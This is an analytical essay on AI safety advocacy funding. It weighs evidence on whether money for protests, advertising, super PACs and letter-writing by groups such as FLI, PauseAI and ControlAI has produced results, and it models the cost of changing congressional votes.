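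Super PACs also put a different kind of pressure on politicians. Protests and letters from constituents show members of Congress that some voters care about an issue, while a super PAC shows them that a handful of donors may spend millions for or against them in the next election. A super PAC can grow very quickly because it needs no supporters, but it leaves no local groups or members behind after the election. Charities such as FLI and PauseAI US can't use this tactic because they are barred from supporting candidates.

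Even the safety side's election money comes largely from people who want AI development to continue under better rules. NDTV Profit described both alliances as promoters of AI. Public First therefore differs from pause groups in its aims as well as in how much money it has.

Industry money did more than philanthropy to bring about this new tactic. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs, said that Leading the Future had motivated him "in particular". His gift was larger than PauseAI US's 2026 budget. Some individuals outside the largest philanthropy could therefore have paid for a great deal of protest, but at least one preferred to spend on elections.

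By autumn, both networks had learned how unpopular AI money was. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler reported in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that the networks "largely retreated" from supporting candidates directly in general elections. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. FLI's advertisements were cheaper, and FLI could put its name to them.

### Calls to slow down from inside the laboratories

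Calls for a slower pace also came from AI companies in 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a London lecture in May, before the Hugging Face attack, that in "the absence of a coordinated, global slowdown", many developers in many countries were building powerful technology at great speed, To Vima reported. He worried that AI systems could soon begin to improve themselves. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, described political institutions as extremely slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

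On 28 July laboratory employees published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. By September the heads of the largest laboratories were publicly discussing a slowdown.

The letter could be seen as a victory for the people who had been asking for a pause since 2023, and the alternative funders may well have paid for some of the work on it. Two non-profits organised it, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. One was Encode, which has had general support from FLI and through SFF.

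But an organiser can only collect signatures from people who are ready to sign, and the signers' published reasons are mostly about what they see at work. The letter cites the prospect that AI will take over AI research, and the competition that stops any one company from slowing down. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, named two tests in which models find and exploit software flaws. Several others mentioned recent incidents. In the comments Mowshowitz quoted, no one credits a protest or an advertisement.

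The signers also kept their distance from the pause groups. They asked the US government to help build the tools for a coordinated slowdown in case the world ever needs one, but they did not ask anyone to slow down now. Mowshowitz argued on thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that so many senior people could sign because of this distinction and the use of "pacing" instead of "pause". One OpenAI employee wrote that he was "not in favor of stopping", while Soares complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. If outside pressure had produced the letter, it would probably be closer to what the outsiders wanted.

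The pattern of signatures is another small piece of evidence. By a count on the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind combined. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. OpenAI and DeepMind have had demonstrators outside their offices, yet their staff were much less likely to sign. The difference probably reflects whom each company hires, since Anthropic has always attracted people who worry about AI.

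The companies also had their own reasons to want a coordinated slowdown. A laboratory that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but it loses much less if everyone slows down together. The leading laboratories might even gain if the rules made it harder for newcomers to catch up. These incentives don't show that Amodei or Pachocki is insincere, but a chief executive can want a coordinated slowdown without having paid any attention to the people outside.

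None of this rules out slower influence. Many of the signers had probably read MIRI's work years earlier, and the 2023 letter made it respectable for scientists to recommend a slowdown in public. People who have heard an argument for years often forget where it came from, so the lack of credit in the comments doesn't prove there was no influence. But the argument also reached the laboratories through inside channels, such as safety research and conversations with colleagues, and Coefficient funded much of that.

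### How much the money changed each tactic

FLI's money changed advertising more than any other tactic. The field had no national advertising campaign before it, and FLI could commit up to $8 million without persuading any outside donors. Other money for publicity had appeared by 2026, so the effect of FLI's money may have been to bring such a campaign forward by a year or two and give it a stronger message. Open letters needed the money much less. FLI already had the well-known friends it needed for its letters when it was poor, and the laboratory staff needed little more than a website and some organisers for theirs.

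Constituent lobbying on AI safety is still tiny, but this money is probably why it has paid organisers. FLI's offer of up to $5 million is the largest known sum for organising voters on AI safety, and no other funder has made a similar offer. FLI's grant also helped PauseAI US plan a budget about 50% larger than before. It is unclear how long the change will last, because FLI promised its grantees funding for only one year at a time and most of them worked on other causes before AI.

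Protests would have happened without this money, since volunteers started them in 2023 and a few hundred people can hold a march without paid staff. The money let some of those volunteers work full time, so they could run chapters in more countries and organise larger events than they could have managed in their evenings. Protest remains the cheapest of the main tactics, at less than $1 million a year, and its supporters would find it harder than those of any other main tactic to replace FLI as a funder.

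## What evidence is there that the money bought results?

The groups that received this money can show that they did a lot with it, but they have much less evidence of what changed as a result. Nearly everything they report is an output, meaning something a campaign produces, such as signatures, video views, protesters or meetings with politicians. They report few outcomes, which are changes in what other people think or do, such as a shift in public opinion, a vote, a law or a change in a company's behaviour.

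| Group | Outputs it reports | Nearest thing to an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | More than 33,000 signatures on its 2023 letter; more than 650 people at its 2026 assembly | Governments scheduled more AI safety summits after FLI urged them to |
| PauseAI | Thousands of emails to representatives in 14 countries; a conference at the European Parliament | A prominent member of that parliament suggested stricter rules |
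| PauseAI UK | A march of about 300 people; an open letter that 60 policymakers signed | Google gave British government testers early access to a model |
| PauseAI Germany | Briefings for more than 40 members of the Bundestag; a statement that 152 professors signed | None reported |
| ControlAI | Briefings for 18 members of the US Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months | More than 100 British parliamentarians publicly backed AI safety measures |

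The best candidate for a result comes from PauseAI UK, which wrote an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *TIME* covered the letter at length and established that Google had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI's only evidence for a connection is the timing, and Google may have planned to give access anyway. But the whole chapter costs only about £100,000 a year, so even a modest chance that the letter made the difference would be good value.

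The suggestion in the European Parliament is weaker evidence because it is still far from a legislative proposal. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the EU's AI Act through the parliament, raised the idea of restricting AI development above certain levels of capability. PauseAI attributes this to its February 2026 conference, which eight members of the parliament attended.

The London march, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, took place the same month and was covered by the BBC and *MIT Technology Review*. PauseAI organised it with groups that worry about the harm AI does today. PauseAI says that at a citizens' assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms decided of their own accord to support a pause. Such a change of view would be a result, but the evidence for it is the organisers' impression of people who had just spent an afternoon among supporters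 of a pause.

PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns until early 2026, when it began using an online tool for emailing politicians. Nobody can now reconstruct what its earlier campaigns achieved.

### PauseAI's case for a movement

In its mid-2026 appeal for money, PauseAI made an argument that would justify funding it even without a record of outcomes:

1. Politicians who accept that AI could be catastrophic still won't act unless voters press them.
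2. Organised voters can make it safe, or even rewarding, for those politicians to act.
3. Organising voters is cheap, and hardly anyone is doing it.

PauseAI illustrates the claim about politicians with an imaginary Member of the European Parliament. An expert gives her an excellent briefing on AI risk and she believes it, but she does nothing because her constituents write to her about other things. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, compares her to the fund managers he used to work with, whose clients would forgive losses when everyone else was losing money too but would leave a manager who lost money alone.

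Saskia Bricmont, an MEP, told PauseAI's Brussels conference that she agreed but needed more public support. She is only one politician, and this was an easy thing to say to a room full of campaigners. But FLI also saw a need for more public support when it offered money for organising in 2025.

Politicians have also acted on AI without much pressure from voters. The EU passed its AI Act, and California's legislature passed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. PauseAI concedes that countries agreed to moratoria on things such as human cloning without a strong constituency behind them, but argues that the commercial and military reasons to keep building AI are much stronger. That is plausible, and it means the case for needing public pressure is stronger for a pause than for milder laws.

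Two field experiments support the claim that organised voters can change legislators' votes. Michael Dickens, a donor, describes them in *Writing Your Representatives*. Researchers randomly chose which state legislators would hear from volunteers about a coming bill, then compared their votes with those of the others. In New Hampshire, about three emails per legislator raised support for the bill by 20 percentage points. In Michigan, about 22 phone calls raised it by 12 points.

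Each experiment covered a single bill, and a New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Members of the US Congress were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013, so three more messages would hardly be noticeable. The Michigan legislators who received 65 calls were, if anything, less responsive than those who received 22 or 33, although the difference could be due to chance.

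In one survey, congressional staff said personal messages influence them more than form letters. PauseAI's emailing tool produces a personalised message in under a minute, but the result may look much like a form letter to the person who opens it. PauseAI replies that experts can make the argument, and the emails only need to show that many voters care.

### Rain and protest

Protests are harder to study because people protest about things that are already becoming popular. In *Do protests work?*, Dickens reviewed five studies that mostly avoided this problem by using rainfall. Rain keeps people at home, and whether it rains on the day of a protest is close to random. If places where it rained went on to vote differently from places where it stayed dry, the protest probably caused the difference.

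Rain on the day of the Tea Party protests in April 2009 reduced the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by about one percentage point. The researchers checked this result against 627 other dates, and rain on almost none of them had as large an effect. A study of the Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar check because rain in several periods before the protests also seemed to predict the result, so Dickens left it out of his combined estimates. Another study found that violent protests in the 1960s backfired.

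Dickens is about 90% confident that protests work in certain contexts, though he had given money to PauseAI US and admits he would prefer to find that they do. He estimates that every extra 1% of the population that protests changes vote share by roughly 12 points, but this estimate combines only two studies, on the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March.

The London march was far smaller, with three hundred people, or about 0.003% of London's population. The same ratio would give a shift of 0.04 points, far too small to detect. A march can also influence people through the news. *Go Mobilize*, which compares AI protests with those against genetically modified crops, notes that both got far more coverage than their numbers would suggest. But the London march had no national election to influence, and the evidence that protest affects laws is weaker. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature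 Review* rates the evidence that protest affects public opinion and voting as moderate, and the evidence on policymakers as mixed.

### Is it cheap and neglected?

PauseAI is cheap to run, even counting the unpaid work its budget leaves out, but a low budget isn't evidence that the work succeeds.

Organising is neglected compared with research. Dickens reviewed 34 areas of work and 77 organisations for the research group Rethink Priorities. According to the summary on the EA Forum, he found that advocacy for putting policies into practice and communication about them were neglected. But PauseAI's claim to be the only group building a worldwide movement for a pause depends on a narrow definition. PauseAI US also organises voters, ControlAI helps the public write to politicians, and FLI has paid unions and parents' groups to take up AI.

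### Could such a movement work?

Public opinion may have little influence on a decision as large as a pause. PauseAI replies that an organised group of voters has more influence than the same number of people answering a poll. Research on whether public opinion influences policy is inconclusive. Dickens cites a systematic review in which some studies found the public mattered a great deal, while others found elites and interest groups mattered far more. One study of climate bills in California found that letters from small, less politically active groups made a bill more likely to pass committee. A pause would affect national security and need agreement between governments, so a state climate bill is a very rough comparison.

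Another objection is that nobody can build a large enough movement in time. PauseAI wants to reach a critical mass in two to three years by having each organiser train others, as Ella Baker did in the American civil rights movement. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the money would produce a large, effective movement in under two years. PauseAI steadily attracts new volunteers and added ten local groups in France in about half a year, but its largest march drew 300 people after nearly three years of organising.

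Some sceptics in the field think that a protest movement that has barely grown for many months is unlikely to start growing. They also doubt that starting early helps, since people could organise after a shocking event. PauseAI thinks the organisation has to exist before the event, because there will be no time to train anyone afterwards. The incidents of summer 2026 were a chance to test these views. If PauseAI publishes its membership figures from before and after July, they would be better evidence than anything either side has offered so far.

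A movement could also polarise the issue or turn into a campaign against AI in general. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) observe that AI has not so far become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. PauseAI relies on control over its chapters to prevent both outcomes, and it refuses to work with anyone who advocates violence, but it does not control PauseAI US or Stop AI. PauseAI also recruits by appealing to worries about jobs, which may attract people who want less AI of every kind.

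Research on other causes has found mixed public reactions to disruptive protest. In three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, extreme tactics such as blocking traffic reduced support for the cause. British climate activists seem to have done less damage. Social Change Lab's *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss* found no loss of support in three YouGov surveys of about 2,000 people each, taken around a wave of protests by Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* found that reading one article about such activism had weak effects. On this evidence, PauseAI's lawful marches are unlikely to do much harm, though Stop AI's blockades might.

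The objection that a pause is unattainable is harder to answer. PauseAI thinks a pause needs public demand, agreement among experts, willing governments in several major powers, a workable technical plan, and a movement ready to exploit a crisis. If each independently had a 50% chance, the chance of getting all five would be about 3%. Strong public demand would make governments more willing, so the conditions aren't independent and the true figure should be higher. But PauseAI has no organised presence in Asia, and a pause that excluded China would not last.

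PauseAI replies that people who believe a race can't be stopped help make that true, and that voters who worry about catastrophe would also help pass lesser laws. I find the second argument more persuasive. If lesser laws are the likely benefit, donors should look for evidence that the movement has helped pass some.

Finally, campaigning might make things worse. Vitalik Buterin warned of a backlash. A reader of ControlAI's fundraising post *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence) pointed out that early warnings about AI helped inspire OpenAI and Anthropic, and predicted that politicians who understood AI's power would race to build it. ControlAI replied that company founders can act on their own, while democratic governments spread decisions among many people, which favours caution. Another reader answered that politics had worked very well for creating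 atomic weapons. Neither side can test this, but powerful people already know a great deal about AI, so one more briefing probably adds less danger than the early warnings did.

### Do AI safety campaigns change minds?

We found no experiment on the effect of an AI protest, and very few experiments test AI safety messages. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* proposes experiments of this kind.

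The largest reported shift in opinion followed a talk and discussion at Harvard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the audience's answers before and after. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% agreed afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. The reported correlations imply that only about 90 people answered. They had chosen to attend, and their starting estimate of 50% shows how unusual they were. The people who knew least about the subject changed their views most, which is encouraging for campaigners, but the survey doesn't show whether the change lasted.

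The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran a much larger set of experiments, involving 10,800 people, using news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms, though they remained much more concerned about present harms. Reading a headline in a survey is very different from seeing a television advertisement.

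*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* uses the Hoes and Gilardi experiments to argue that campaigns should start with everyday harms. It also cites a survey by the Seismic Foundation of more than 10,000 people in five countries, in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Extinction warnings became more common over the same period. Concern might have fallen further without them, and differences in the questions or samples can produce large swings, so the drop doesn't prove that the warnings failed. But anyone who claims that the campaigns of those years raised public concern has to explain the drop.

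*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) makes a similar case from survey data in five countries. It identifies two groups, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", as the most receptive to messages about everyday harms and the most likely to take part in civic action. FLI's 2026 advertisements about children and work fit this advice. Brodeur found in an experiment that negative messages about AI's energy use, another everyday concern, increased support for regulation, but people who want AI regulated for that reason may not want a pause.

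In an experiment, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and jobs, and tracked signatures on real Change.org petitions to measure action as well as opinion. They found widespread pessimism about jobs but limited knowledge of the subject. An AI safety group could use the same method to test whether its message leads people to act.

Polls show public support for AI regulation, but they don't show that the campaigns created it. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered American voters surveyed wanted stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. In Britain, 72% of the public told the Ada Lovelace Institute that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass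 movement?*.

No randomized test of FLI's Protect What's Human campaign has turned up, so nobody outside FLI can say what a campaign of up to $8 million achieved. FLI is the one funder here that could easily afford such a test. It could show its advertisements in some randomly chosen media markets and not in others, then poll both. It would need larger polls than the one it commissioned on its declaration, which had 1,004 respondents, because two polls of that size give a margin of error of more than four points on the difference, and most advertising has a smaller effect than that.

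### What would a further dollar buy?

Dickens announced in late 2025 that he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US. He thinks a global ban is a bad plan that probably won't work, but less bad than any other he knows. In the abstract, he prefers talking to policymakers and drafting laws to holding protests. He chose PauseAI US because it had little money and was organising lawful protests and running letter campaigns on particular bills, both of which he thought somebody should do. He counted the protests' lack of visible effect over the previous year as weak evidence against them.

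One of his reasons, that no grantmaker supported PauseAI US, was probably out of date, because FLI had apparently already chosen it for a grant. SFF's recommenders, who were also judging where another dollar would do the most good, preferred other groups.

ControlAI estimated in a post that $50 million a year would give it about a 10% chance of securing a ban on superintelligence, and $500 million a year about 30%. By those figures, returns diminish sharply, with each percentage point costing $5 million a year up to the first $50 million and $22.5 million a year after that. But two of the post's authors guessed the probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", and changed the post's title after readers complained. The estimates reflect ControlAI's confidence and are little evidence of what the money would achieve.

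Dickens's model of letter-writing at least starts from experiments on how much each message affects state legislators. He reduced that effect to be cautious and used congressional records to estimate how often a small shift in votes would have changed the result. He also adjusted for the size of the country and doubled the number of messages needed, because Congress gets more attention. His median estimate is that changing the outcome of one vote in Congress takes 2.2 million messages and $58 million worth of volunteers' time, or about $26 a message.

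Suppose PauseAI US spends half of its $440,000 budget on letter campaigns, which produce 22,000 letters that people would not otherwise have written. Each letter then costs donors $10. The campaigns have about a 1% chance of changing the outcome of one vote, so the expected cost is $22 million per changed outcome. The budget split and number of letters are invented, and the table shows how the results change under different assumptions.

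| Assumption | Donors' money | Volunteers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $22 million | $58 million | $80 million |
| The same budget produces ten times as many letters | $2.2 million | $58 million | $60 million |
| Letters take a tenth of the time and work just as well | $22 million | $5.8 million | $28 million |
| Each letter has a tenth of the effect | $220 million | $580 million | $800 million |

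The effect of each letter matters most because it changes both costs. It is also the least certain number, since it comes from two state bills and Congress may be very different from New Hampshire's legislature. Dickens's 90% range is 810,000 to 17 million messages. The value of volunteers' time matters second most. A donor who thinks the volunteers would otherwise have done nothing useful can ignore that column, which lowers the starting case from $80 million to $22 million.

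Whether these prices are worth paying depends on the bill. Dickens thinks he would pay $58 million for a federal version of the AI safety laws in California or New York, and would rather put $30 million into that than into more technical research. Those laws are much weaker than a pause. In his model, the median cost of changing a vote in California's legislature is $3.1 million, about a nineteenth of the cost in Congress, which suggests that donors should look beyond Washington. He thinks California's rules matter less than federal ones, but not ten times less.
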